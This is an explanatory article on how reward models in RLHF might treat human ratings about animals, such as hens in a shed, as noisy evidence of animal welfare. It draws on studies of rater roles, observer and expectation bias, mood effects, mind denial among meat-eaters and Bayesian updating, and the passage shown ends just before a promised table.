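# Treating human ratings about animals as noisy evidence of animal welfare

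## What it means to treat a rating about an animal as evidence

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on human judgments. They show people, called raters (or annotators in many papers), two answers to the same question and record which one each rater prefers. A system that infers from these choices what is better or worse is called a preference learner. Some of the questions concern animals. A learner can treat the raters' choices as settling how much an animal counts, or as imperfect evidence of the animal's welfare, meaning how well or badly its life or present state is for the animal itself. In the second case, welfare is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that a learner must infer from its effects.

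Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many hens will fit in a garden shed and how to get the most eggs from them. Answer A gives a number of birds, a feed and a lighting schedule. Answer B recommends the same feed and lighting but fewer birds, and explains that hens need room to spread their wings and somewhere to dust-bathe. Seven of ten raters prefer A. The developer now knows which answer most of the raters preferred, but has no observations of hens.

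### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually use such a split in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the method into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number predicting how good an answer is. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the training can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

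A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the comparisons to the rewards. Give each answer a hidden reward, R(A) and R(B). The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's lead grows. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the hen question alone, the best fit is the gap that gives 70%, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A real reward model fits thousands of comparisons at once, so its gap would be close to this figure but not exactly equal to it. Rewards of 1.85 and 1 fit the votes as well as rewards of 101.85 and 101. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely, given the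 model's assumptions. A reward of zero therefore does not indicate that a hen's life, or anything else being rated, is neutral.

The formula contains no term for the hen. The figure of 0.85 describes how much more these raters liked one piece of text than another. Drawing a conclusion about human values from it requires the further premise that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for those values. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists this premise among the method's presumptions. Drawing a conclusion about hens requires additional premises.

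Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that proposals to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard animals. There is some experimental evidence that ordinary training shifts what models write about animals. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, took a small language model that already had extra training on documents favouring compassion for animals, and trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness data or coding data. They scored the models on ANIMA, a benchmark from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) in which another language model grades answers to questions about animals on 13 ethical dimensions. On the English questions, the starting model scored 60.2%, compared with 35.7% after imitation training on helpfulness data and 65.2% after imitation training on coding data.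 On questions in several languages, copies trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model scored 15.4% after helpfulness data and 30.3% after coding data.

The reinforcement-learning comparison is closer to the hen case, but its two runs used different reward models as well as different data, so raters' views of animals may not explain the gap. Seawell and colleagues make a more relevant point in passing, that annotator guidelines do not cover compassion for animals. If they are right, the ten raters had to decide for themselves whether to consider the hens' welfare.

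### What job the raters are doing

How a developer should interpret the seven votes depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that the technical literature tends to conflate.

Under extension, raters answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft threshold of 75%. How much a hen counts then depends entirely on the designers' instructions. The advocacy group Animal Ethics observes in *Why current language models should align* that "harm" in this setting usually means harm to people, institutions or property. A rater who applies such a definition faithfully has no reason to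 mark A down, so the vote for A reflects the definition.

Treating a rating as evidence means assuming that raters know or notice something the designers do not, and that their answers give the designers a reason to change their beliefs. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

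Under authority, raters settle a question because they are a representative sample of the public, like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if it gives them no reason to believe anything. This is awkward when the question is about hens, because the sample represents the people who buy eggs and use chatbots, not the hens. Coyne does not discuss this problem. A fair public vote might legitimately settle what a chatbot says about hens, but it cannot settle whether a hen's feet hurt.

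Coyne shows that choosing a different role for a rating changes the whole procedure, and that ratings used as evidence need to be divided further by what they are evidence about. Here is how the procedures would differ for the hen question.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgments | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat it as noise; correct or remove raters who diverge |
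| Evidence about the fact | People who know about hens, such as poultry vets | Given what you know, how would hens fare under each answer? | Treat it as a sign that somebody is mistaken; a majority verdict may be defensible |
| Evidence about the community's view | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this way of keeping hens acceptable? | Keep the percentages, because the spread is the finding |
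| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot raise the hens' welfare when the user has not asked? | Settle it by a fair procedure, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

The instruction raters receive is often some version of "which answer is better?", which fits every row. Coyne calls the result fragmentation. One of the seven may have been applying their best guess at company policy while another was sincerely reporting that hens do fine in sheds, but the reward model receives the same vote from both.

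### The hen's state and the public's opinion

Raters can provide evidence about how a hen is faring or about what people think of hens. Both are factual questions, but they require different data.

To answer the first question, someone needs information about the hen, such as footage of the shed, health records or an hour spent watching her. Raters are qualified by what they know, so a thousand people who have never looked closely at a hen add little to one who has. Agreement between qualified raters suggests that they are converging on something real, but they may share a mistake, so the three raters who preferred B may be right and the seven wrong.

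The second question can be answered without a hen. The sample must resemble the population, but expertise is no advantage, and a developer who threw out the answers of people who know little about poultry would bias the poll. If the ten people had been asked for their own opinion, the seven could not be wrong in the same way. If the ten were also a fair sample, the estimate would be about 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points because the sample is so small.

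The public's view of hens and the hens' welfare are separate quantities, because either can change without the other. A television documentary could shift public opinion in a week without changing how any hen lives. Moving the birds to a larger shed would affect their welfare, but opinion polls would stay the same.

Coyne also argues that when ratings are used to find out whether something harms people, a diverse pool of raters helps, because some harms are visible only to those in a position to suffer them. Ratings of a hen's welfare can't benefit in this way, because they all come from outsiders who infer it from signs. Outsiders' errors therefore matter more here than in most uses of human feedback.

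### From welfare to rating

Four quantities make the route from the animal to the data explicit. The hen has some actual welfare, w. A rater forms a belief, b, which is an estimate of the hen's welfare or of its capacity for welfare. The rater also has an evaluative weight, v, which is how much they think a given amount of the hen's welfare counts. Out of these comes a rating, r, the only quantity that the learner sees. In the simplest case

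r = v × b + error

On a scale from −10 (as bad as a life gets) to +10 (as good as a life gets), a hen with sore feet in a crowded shed might be at w = −6. A rater who sees the hen standing quietly might believe its welfare is b = −2. If that rater gives a hen's welfare half of full weight, so that v = 0.5, the equation predicts a rating of −1. The equation doesn't include w, which affects the rating only through b. To infer the hen's welfare from the rating, a learner therefore needs a model of how beliefs depend on welfare as well as how ratings depend on beliefs. It also needs a way to tell b from v, since different pairs of values can give the same product.

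The error term covers slips and anything else that is assumed to vary at random from one answer to the next. Some of that variation may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's psychological state while working may push preference data in a consistent direction, though this is still a hypothesis and the size of any effect is unknown. Consistent differences between people are easier to document. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three expert reviewers score 40 conversations about animals on how firmly a chatbot held to its stated position on welfare when the user pushed back. The reviewers barely agreed (the average rank correlation between pairs was 0.21), mainly because one of them was harsher than the others by about 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Although these experts were grading a chatbot rather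 than an animal, any rater who marks everything down adds a constant to r that comes from neither belief nor weight, and a realistic version of the equation would need a term for it.

A comparison between two answers depends on even more, because raters respond to everything about a text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a general model in which each answer has a position on several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy or politeness, and each dimension has an importance weight that depends on the context. The hens' welfare can be one such dimension, with v as its weight and the rater's belief as its score. A rater can then reject an answer that mentions welfare and still care about animals. Luong and colleagues' benchmark scoring rules allow for this. An answer gets credit for mentioning welfare in response to a question about a company's purchasing policy,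 but none for lecturing somebody who wants to know how to season chicken soup.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the seven-to-three split might arise. Every rater finds A crisper and less preachy, which gives A 1.5 points. Every rater also expects the advice in B to improve the hens' welfare by 1.3 points and gives that improvement a weight of 0.5, which gives B 0.65 points. A leads by 0.85 points, so by the Bradley-Terry formula raters choose A 70% of the time.

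Nobody appears to have published a model of the whole chain from w to r fitted to ratings about animals. Statisticians have studied latent quantities behind ratings in general, and psychologists have studied how people perceive and value animals, but combining the two for hens is an extrapolation.

### Present state, capacity and moral importance

A rater might explain a vote for A by saying "Hens don't suffer much," which could mean at least three things. The rater may mean that the hens in this shed are not doing badly now, which is a claim about their present state. The rater may mean that hens can't feel very much, however badly they are treated, which is a claim about their capacity. Or the rater may mean that what hens feel does not matter much, which is a judgment of moral importance.

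An animal's present state, w, can change in an hour. Its capacity limits how far w can go in either direction and stays roughly constant for a kind of animal. A belief about either the state or the capacity feeds into b. Moral importance is v. The distinction matters because different findings bear on each. Lameness scores for a flock would correct a rater's mistake about present state, but they would not show whether a lame hen feels what a lame person feels.

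People who think hard about animals hold separate opinions on these matters. Anima International's forum post *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists its author's confidence in separate claims, including 98% that one should treat animals as sentient, using the best evidence to judge how much they can feel, and 10% that hens in battery cages have lives that are good on balance. These are one person's opinions, but they show that someone can be nearly certain that an animal can feel and still need to judge separately how its life is going. The post also cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities, whose 90% range for a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering, relative to a human's, is 0.005 to 1.031. A rater could assume almost any value in that range without contradicting the estimate, and b for the same pig in the same pen would differ about two-hundredfold between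 the two ends.

The importance people give an individual can also differ from the capacities they attribute to it. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people on dilemmas from earlier psychological research. A human and a chimpanzee are both dying of a disease, and there is medicine for only one. The descriptions hold the capacity to suffer constant and vary cognitive capacity, with some versions stating that the two individuals are equal. The 296 American participants favoured the human in every human-chimpanzee pairing, whatever the capacities. If they accepted the descriptions, beliefs about capacity cannot explain the preference, and much of it must come from v or from something other than the animal's welfare. But they may not have accepted the descriptions, and they may also have been thinking of the human's longer life expectancy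 or of dependent relatives, both of which Jotautaitė and colleagues raise about similar dilemmas.

### The objection that a value is not a measurement

Someone could accept all of these distinctions and still think the project is mistaken, on the grounds that a rating expresses a value and is evidence only of that value. On this view, a person who holds that cheap eggs matter more than a hen's comfort is saying what they care about, not estimating something they could get wrong. Coyne's own criteria support this objection. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne holds that evidence is the wrong way to treat raters and that extension or authority may be the right one. How much a hen's welfare should count looks like such a question. Philosophers who believe in moral truths could reply that v is itself evidence of the correct weight,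 but that reply depends on the old dispute over whether moral truths exist, and the project does not need it.

The better reply concerns b. Suppose the raters who expected the advice in B to improve the hens' welfare by 1.3 points learn more about crowded sheds and now put the improvement at 4. Their weight is still 0.5, so the improvement adds 2 points to B, against the 1.5 that A gains from its crispness. B now leads by 0.5, and the formula gives it 62% of the choices, although nobody's values have changed. The original majority for A rested on a belief about hens, and facts about hens determine whether that belief was right. To the extent that ratings depend on such beliefs, a learner that copies the ratings also copies any mistakes in those beliefs.

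The evidence is mixed on how far preferences depend on beliefs. The chimpanzee dilemmas suggest that preferences stay the same when the stated facts change. Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave language models 1,003 statements expressing speciesist attitudes (favouring or slighting a being because of its species), and found that the models recognised 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They conclude that the failing is evaluative, not epistemic. But a model can label a remark about goose liver correctly without holding any accurate belief about the state of the goose, so the test leaves b largely unexamined. Among people, experiments on mind denial, in which someone attributes fewer mental capacities to an animal because they eat or use it, suggest that some of what looks like the effect of values is the effect of beliefs.

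The objection still holds when v is zero. The equation then reduces to r = error, and the rating carries no information about the hen, however well the rater has perceived it. An experienced farmer, for example, might be able to spot a sick bird from across the yard but not care about it. The learner would find out nothing about welfare by asking this farmer which answer is better, but the farmer may be the best person to ask how the bird is doing. Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and rules. For animals, that would mean asking informed people how the hens are faring and separately asking the public how much the hens' welfare should count. The answers about how the hens are faring would still depend on whether people can tell what a hen is feeling.

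## How raters misjudge what an animal is feeling now

Nobody can check a rater's belief about a hen directly against the hen's welfare. People who build datasets for emotion-recognition software have the same problem. *CREMD* (Baek, Cao and Blackwell, 2026), which presents a crowd-sourced dataset of dog emotions, points out that assessments of a dog's emotions are subjective and that there is no standard method for establishing what the dog truly feels. Asking experts doesn't fully solve this. *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs*, a 2023 review, warns that experts may agree that a dog looks happy only because they share an idea of how happy dogs look.

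Some researchers show people the same recording of an animal but change something other than the recording. If the ratings change, the animal's behaviour cannot be the reason.

### One dog in different scenes

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University used one dog for both experiments in their paper *Barking up the wrong tree* (2025). According to the NZ Herald, Molinaro filmed Oliver, her family's 14-year-old pointer-beagle mix, while her father did things Oliver was likely to enjoy or dislike. These included showing him a leash or a toy, scolding him gently, and bringing out a cat.

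In an experiment by Molinaro and Wynne, 383 people, mostly or entirely students, watched clips of an old dog named Oliver, either with his surroundings visible or against a black background. When they could see what was happening, they rated his emotions as more positive in the pleasant situations than in the unpleasant ones. When they saw only Oliver, their average ratings were equally positive for both. Molinaro and Wynne did not know how Oliver felt about what they had shown him. The raters may have failed to read him, but the situations were mild, and an old dog may not have reacted very differently to them or minded the scolding much.

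For the other experiment, they spliced footage of Oliver reacting to one thing with footage of Molinaro's father presenting another. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that they tested six combinations, some matched and some mismatched. In one, a new group of 485 people saw a vacuum cleaner paired with Oliver's response to his leash. The situation influenced the ratings more than the dog's behavior did. Molinaro told ASU News, in *Think you understand your dog?*, that people described the dog as agitated when he seemed to be reacting to the vacuum cleaner, but as happy and calm when he seemed to be reacting in exactly the same way to a leash.

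The raters did not realise that the situation had distorted their ratings. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports that when asked which cues they had used, they chose the situation least often. A developer who asked raters to explain their answers would therefore probably not discover the distortion.

Wynne's summary that "there's no evidence at all that people actually see the dog" is too strong as a claim about people in general. In *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs* (2012), 2,163 adults watched videos that a panel of dog professionals had already sorted into happy and fearful. The probability of calling a fearful dog fearful rose from 30% among people who had never lived with a dog to more than 70% among professionals. Experienced people were evidently picking up something from the dogs, though it may have been only what professionals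 take for fear, since professionals chose the labels. With Oliver, experience seems to have had the opposite effect. Faunalytics reports that people with more experience of dogs were less likely to identify his negative states. One possible reason is that the 2012 videos showed fear that professionals could already see, whereas Molinaro and Wynne sorted Oliver's clips by what had happened to him.

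Wynne also accepts that people might read their own dogs more accurately and would probably notice intense terror, which the researchers did not inflict on Oliver. Molinaro's father, who had acted in the videos, also misread the edited versions, but this is evidence from only one person and one dog.

### What a difference between ratings measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a clip of Oliver at 7 out of 10 when it appears beside a leash and at 4 when it appears beside a vacuum cleaner. Oliver's behaviour is the same in both versions, and so is whatever he felt when Molinaro filmed him. The 3-point difference therefore comes from the surroundings, and we can calculate it without knowing how he felt.

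If the ratings and Oliver's state share a scale, the 3-point difference between the ratings sets a minimum for the error. If both ratings were off by less than 1.5 points, they would be less than 3 points apart, so at least one is off by 1.5 points or more. The difference does not show which rating is closer to the truth, since Oliver's true state might have been 7, 4 or 2. Even if the two ratings had been identical, both could have been wrong by the same amount.

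All of this depends on the animal staying the same, which is hard to guarantee with live animals. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes a 1960s study in which Robert Rosenthal and colleagues gave students rats to train. They told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at the tasks, and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats came from the same colony, yet those described as good performed better. The students handled the rats, so their expectations could have changed the rats' behavior as well as the scores, whereas raters watching a recorded video can't affect how the animal behaves.

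### Scoring animals after a false briefing

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) tested whether expectations affect how people with some training score animals on video. They taught veterinary students three scoring methods and showed them each recording twice, slightly altered the second time so that the students would not recognise it. The researchers gave the students true information about the animals at one viewing and false information at the other.

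| Animals | What the students scored | What the briefing changed | How the scores moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | Ratio of positive to negative interactions | Whether breeders had selected the pigs for high social breeding value, a genetic estimate of a pig's effect on its pen-mates | Higher ratio for the supposedly sociable pigs |
| Cattle | Degree of panting | Air temperature, given as 5 °C higher than it was | More panting in the supposed heat |
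| Hens | Emotional expression, using a fixed list of terms | Whether the farm was organic or conventional | More positive and fewer negative emotions on the supposedly organic farm |

The hen task is the closest to what a preference learner would need from raters. It uses qualitative behaviour assessment, in which observers watch a group of animals and mark on a line how strongly each of a list of descriptive terms applies. Researchers use the method on real farms, often with little standardisation of observers. The studies in *Literature review of the use of Qualitative Behaviour Assessment* (2026) range from those with official observer training to those with none reported. In the experiment, the size of a student's shift was related to the student's opinion of how hens fare on organic and conventional farms, so the word "organic" affected ratings through what the student already believed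 about such farms.

When observers score the same clip twice, their scores can drift through repetition alone. In *Varying image assessment of pecking injuries in Turkeys while performing repetitions* (2025), observers who classified pictures repeatedly came to call fewer birds uninjured, perhaps because they had become better at spotting injuries. If the false briefing always came second, an experimenter couldn't separate the effect of expectation from this drift, so the order needs to vary.

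A classroom experiment with pigeons is often a better example of what can go wrong with the method than of observer bias. In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) emailed some students that a flock was nearly starving and others that it was overfed. All the students then watched the same 62-second video of about 200 pigeons. They estimated what share of the flock was feeding, and each counted the pecks of two birds they had chosen.

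Students who said they expected well-fed birds counted 36.9% fewer pecks per minute than those who expected hungry ones (95% credible interval 9.8% to 56%, the range that the statistical model gives a 95% probability). But 24 of the 81 students stated the opposite expectation to the one in their email, probably because they had not read it. When Keaney and colleagues compared students by their randomly assigned email, the difference fell to 15.8%, with an interval from well below zero to 41.8%. The 36.9% difference is therefore a correlation, and it could have arisen because some students picked busy pigeons and then concluded that the flock must be hungry.

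The students also chose different birds to count. Only about 10% of their counts were of pigeons that never fed, compared with 34% in a random sample from the video. Expectation made no detectable difference to their estimates of the share of the flock that was feeding, the only task in which they all judged the same birds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where people look than about how they interpret what they see. This still matters for animal ratings, because a rater watching a shed full of hens also has to choose which ones to look at.

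Professional researchers may be less suggestible than students, but they have more to gain from a particular result. Keaney and colleagues cite a comparison in evolutionary biology in which experiments without blind scoring reported effects 27% larger in the expected direction than blind ones. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (2013) lists four conditions that make observations more prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, reliance on subjective judgment and an observer with an interest in the result. Ratings of how a farm animal feels meet the first three, and raters who eat the animal may have an interest in the result.

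Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias, blinding observers*, surveyed conference delegates who study the behaviour of farm and companion animals. The delegates thought that assessing animals' emotional states and describing their personalities were among the tasks most open to expectation bias. They also thought that the bias had affected their own results less than those of their peers.

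### The rater's own mood

An effect of the rater's own mood is easier to call a mistake than an effect of a leash in the picture, because only the leash could be evidence of how the dog feels. Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, tested for an effect of mood with nine short videos, which showed three dogs on a black background, each dog in a presumed positive, neutral and negative state. They expected people in a good mood to see happier dogs, because earlier experiments had mostly found this pattern with human faces.

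Molinaro and Wynne first used photographs of people, objects and landscapes to put 291 students into a good, neutral or bad mood. The photographs changed the students' moods a great deal but had no detectable effect on how they rated dogs in videos. They then repeated the experiment with 296 new students and photographs of dogs. This time, contrary to what Molinaro and Wynne had expected, students who had seen cheerful photographs rated the dogs in the videos as feeling worse than students who had seen sad ones did. The effect was clearest for the neutral videos and absent for the negative ones. It was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in students' average ratings of how good or bad the dogs felt. Ratings of how calm or agitated the dogs were did not change.

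Molinaro and Wynne consider several explanations for this contrast effect and find none that fits. It may come from comparison between dogs more than from mood. A dog lying on the floor may look glum after several photographs of delighted dogs, whereas photographs of landscapes provide no such comparison. The students also described each dog's feelings in their own words, and those descriptions did not differ detectably between the groups. If that result is right, the photographs may have changed how students used the 10-point scale without changing what they believed about the dogs. The distortion would then enter between the belief, b, and the rating, r. But free descriptions may be too coarse to show a small effect.

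In the earlier experiments with Oliver, by contrast, people who were happier before the survey rated him as happier. But nobody had assigned people their moods, and a person who tends to tick high numbers would report both a good mood and a happy dog even if neither affected the other. Together, the results do not support a simple correction such as subtracting a point from cheerful people's ratings.

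### When it is reasonable to rely on the surroundings

The edited videos of Oliver deceived people, but outside the laboratory, a dog that sees a leash is usually about to go for a walk. *How Do Dogs Behave When Presented with Situations of Different Emotional Valences?* (2023) notes that dogs also behave differently in good and bad situations. A sensible rater would therefore use both the situation and the dog's behavior.

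*Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs* reports that people who had never lived with a dog noticed fear in 30% of frightened dogs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a rater also mistakenly sees fear in 10% of pleased dogs, and that of 1,000 dogs looking at a leash, 900 are pleased and 100 are afraid. The rater then sees fear in 30 frightened dogs and 90 pleased ones. Only 30 of the 120 dogs that look afraid to the rater, or 25%, are afraid, so a dog that looks afraid is still more likely to be pleased. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which combines what one expected beforehand with how well the new evidence fits each possibility.

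A rater who ignores the dogs and always answers "pleased" is right 900 times. A rater who judges only by how the dogs look is right 840 times, correctly identifying 30 of the frightened dogs and 810 of the pleased ones. Even a professional who notices 70% of the frightened dogs, but mistakes pleased dogs for frightened ones just as often, would be right only 880 times. So people who judged Oliver by the leash may have been following a rule that works well in daily life, especially if they could tell little from his behaviour.

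The rule that gets the most answers right also misses all 100 frightened dogs. If the learner's data already show that there is a leash in the picture, a rating based only on the leash adds no information. The learner needs the part of the rating that is based on the dog.

Welfare comes in degrees, so a version with a scale is more useful for hens. Let x be how the hen seems from its appearance and behaviour alone, and m the average welfare that the rater expects of hens in such a place. If the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

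b = k × x + (1 − k) × m

The rater's reading of a hen should get the weight k = V_m / (V_m + V_x), where V_m is the variance of welfare among hens in the same kind of place and V_x is the variance of the rater's errors in reading a hen. This weight rises as those hens differ more from one another and as the rater reads them more accurately.

The hen with sore feet has w = −6, and a rater who reads her correctly has x = −6. If the two variances are equal, k = 0.5. If the rater thinks that hens average +2 on organic farms and −4 on conventional ones, the same footage gives b = −2 when it is labelled "organic" and b = −5 when it is labelled "conventional", a difference of 3 points. Both beliefs are too high, and so is their average of −3.5.

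In general, the gap between the two beliefs is (1 − k) times the difference between the two expectations, because the hen's reading, x, cancels out. This fits the result that students' opinions of organic farming predicted how far their scores moved. The gap alone doesn't determine either factor. A gap of 3 could come from a 1 − k of 0.5 and a difference of 6, or from a 1 − k of 0.25 and a difference of 12.

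A belief of −2 may be a reasonable estimate even though it is wrong for this particular hen. If organic hens really average +2 and vary as much as the rater assumes, hens who look like −6 to this rater will average −2, because some of them are better off than they look.

The weighting misleads in three kinds of case:

- The rater's expectation is wrong. If organic hens actually average −3, the best estimate is −4.5, and the rater's −2 is 2.5 points too high. The same error affects every organic flock that the rater sees.
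- The rater underestimates how much hens in the same kind of place differ. If V_m is really four times V_x, then k should be 0.8 and the best estimate is −4.4.
- Somebody counts the surroundings twice. A learner that receives the rating of −2, treats it as a pure reading of the hen and averages it equally with the +2 expected of organic farms arrives at 0. A hen at −6 now appears to be neither well nor badly off.

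The cattle result also matters because of double counting. Hot weather is a good reason to think that a cow is uncomfortable, but the students' task was to score the panting. A vet who combines an inflated panting score with the temperature counts the temperature twice.

The ten raters who compared answers about the garden shed saw only text and no hens, so k was zero and their beliefs about the birds were just m, what they expected of hens kept that way. None of the experiments with dogs, pigs, cattle, hens or pigeons tested people who were rating text. If the same model applies to the ten raters, their answers can reflect a hen's welfare only as well as their expectations do, and people who eat eggs may have reasons to expect that hens are doing fine.

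## How use as food and other motives distort beliefs about animal minds

The ten raters had to rely on expectations, including a view of how much a hen can feel. A rater who underestimates this capacity scores both good and bad states too close to zero. A mistake about the hen's surroundings can instead shift scores in one direction, as when the label "organic" raised students' scores for a flock.

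Suppose hens in a crowded shed have a hypothetical welfare score of −6 and hens in a roomy one have a score of +4. A rater who correctly identifies what both flocks feel but underestimates the intensity by a quarter would put the scores at −4.5 and +3. Moving a hen to the roomy shed would improve its welfare by 10 points, but the rater would expect only 7.5.

Many people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. The usual account is that people find this conflict unpleasant and ease it through mind denial. *Don't mind meat?* (Bastian and colleagues, 2012) reported three studies supporting this account. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of them with far more people. Reviewers accepted the plan for the repeat studies before any data were collected, which left little room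 to choose an analysis afterwards for its favorable results.

### Perceived mind and edibility

In the first study, 959 American meat-eaters each rated eight animals drawn at random from a list of 32, from gorillas to houseflies. They judged on seven-point scales whether each animal had ten capacities, including pain, fear, memory and morality. They also said whether they would eat the animal, how bad they would feel if they did, and how wrong eating it would be. Jacobs and colleagues averaged the answers for each animal and compared the averages across the 32 animals.

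People were less willing to eat the animals they credited with more mind, with a correlation of −0.45 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.12). The same correlation was −0.42 in 2012. Perceived mind correlated more strongly, at 0.83, with how wrong people thought it would be to eat the animal.

Mind denial would produce the first correlation, but so would people choosing to eat animals they already believed had simpler minds. Kisley (2026), in *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors*, surveyed 343 Americans and another 251 people recruited as vegetarians or vegans. Those with stronger beliefs about animal emotions reported avoiding more products and activities that use animals, such as leather and rodeos. In Kisley's framework the beliefs influence the behaviour, but a survey taken at one time is also consistent with the behaviour influencing the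 beliefs.

The ratings may also be partly right. A prawn probably has fewer of the ten capacities than a gorilla, and someone who had never eaten either might rate them as these participants did.

The correlation also depends on which animals are on the list. A 2019 study by Possidónio and colleagues found no link between perceived mind and edibility. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's large share of mammals and birds, and accept that their own result does not hold for every set of animals. With fewer animals like prawns and snails, perceived mind varies less, so a correlation with edibility is less likely to appear.

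The link between attributing less mind to animals and being more willing to eat them almost disappears when comparing one person with another. Jacobs and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings across animals and found a correlation of only −0.06 between mind attribution and willingness to eat. The true link could be stronger, because people who tick high numbers throughout will report both more mind and more willingness to eat. Even so, with a correlation this weak, a developer could not estimate how much mind a meat-eating rater denies animals from how many kinds of animal they would eat.

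### One animal for the paddock and one for the abattoir

In the second study, the same 959 people saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, each surrounded by grass. In the first description, the animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass with others of its kind. In the second, the animal would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. The researchers randomly assigned which animal was described as bound for slaughter. Participants rated each animal on 15 capacities, and the average rating was 4.81 out of 7 for the paddock animal and 4.66 for the slaughter animal.

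This design supports a causal claim, which the correlations cannot do. Cows and lambs were equally likely to get the slaughter description, so a real difference between the species cannot explain the gap. Each person rated both animals, so differences between people cannot explain it either. People's opinions of cows also could not have influenced which description the cow received. The cause must be the description or something that always came with it.

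Participants always rated the paddock animal first, so the slaughter description always coincided with the second round of ratings. Repetition alone changed the ratings of people who scored pictures of injured turkeys, and the same could have happened here. Jacobs and colleagues found no effect of whether the cow or the lamb came first, or of which study came first, but neither check separates the effect of the description from the effect of its position.

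The paddock description may also have raised ratings, since it mentions companions and a peaceful life. As with the clips of Oliver, the gap does not show which rating is more accurate.

Jacobs and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original study. They divide the average drop of 0.15 points by the standard deviation of the individual drops, about 0.5. The ratings varied more than the drops did, with a standard deviation of about 1 between people, and dividing by that instead gives an effect of only about 0.15. A developer would hardly notice the drop in one person's answers, but if most raters share it, a larger sample will not remove it.

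The third study by Bastian and colleagues tests motive more directly. According to Scientific American, the researchers asked people to commit to eating either slices of meat or wedges of apple later in the session. Everyone wrote an essay on the full life cycle of a butchered animal and then rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Those who expected to eat meat gave lower ratings. Both groups had just written about the same subject, and expecting to eat meat is no evidence about what a sheep can feel, so a natural explanation is that people wanted to feel comfortable eating it. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study, so the most direct test of the motive still needs a replication as good as theirs.

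Meat-eaters also differ in how strongly they deny animal minds. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, tested 355 people in one study and 251 in another. Reminders of the link between meat and suffering led to stronger mind denial among people who were more committed to eating meat, less open to new ideas and experiences, or worse at regulating their emotions. Two groups of meat-eating raters could therefore have different biases.

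### Measuring beliefs against Bayes' rule

The evidence so far compares one rating with another. Researchers need a standard to say that a belief is too low, and there is no agreed score for a pig's capacity for empathy. *Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by testing how people change their beliefs when they receive evidence of known reliability.

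Participants first gave a prior by rating how certain they were that pigs have a given capacity, from 0 (certainly do not) to 100 (certainly do). They then saw a hint that pigs do, or do not, have the capacity. Leach and colleagues had told them that hints were right two times in three, and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question about this. After going through 16 capacities, participants gave their posteriors by rating all 16 again without seeing their earlier answers.

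Take someone who starts at 60 on empathy and receives a positive hint. If pigs have empathy, a positive hint has a probability of 2/3, and if they don't, 1/3. Bayes' rule gives

(0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

so the answer should be 75. The sum is easier with odds. A belief of 60 means odds of 3 to 2, a positive hint doubles them to 3 to 1, and 3 to 1 is 75%. A negative hint halves them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Someone who answers 65 after the positive hint has fallen 10 points short, and someone who answers 80 has gone 5 points too far.

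Leach and colleagues ran five studies with 2,417 people. The table gives the average distance between people's answers and the Bayesian benchmark, in standard deviations of that distance.

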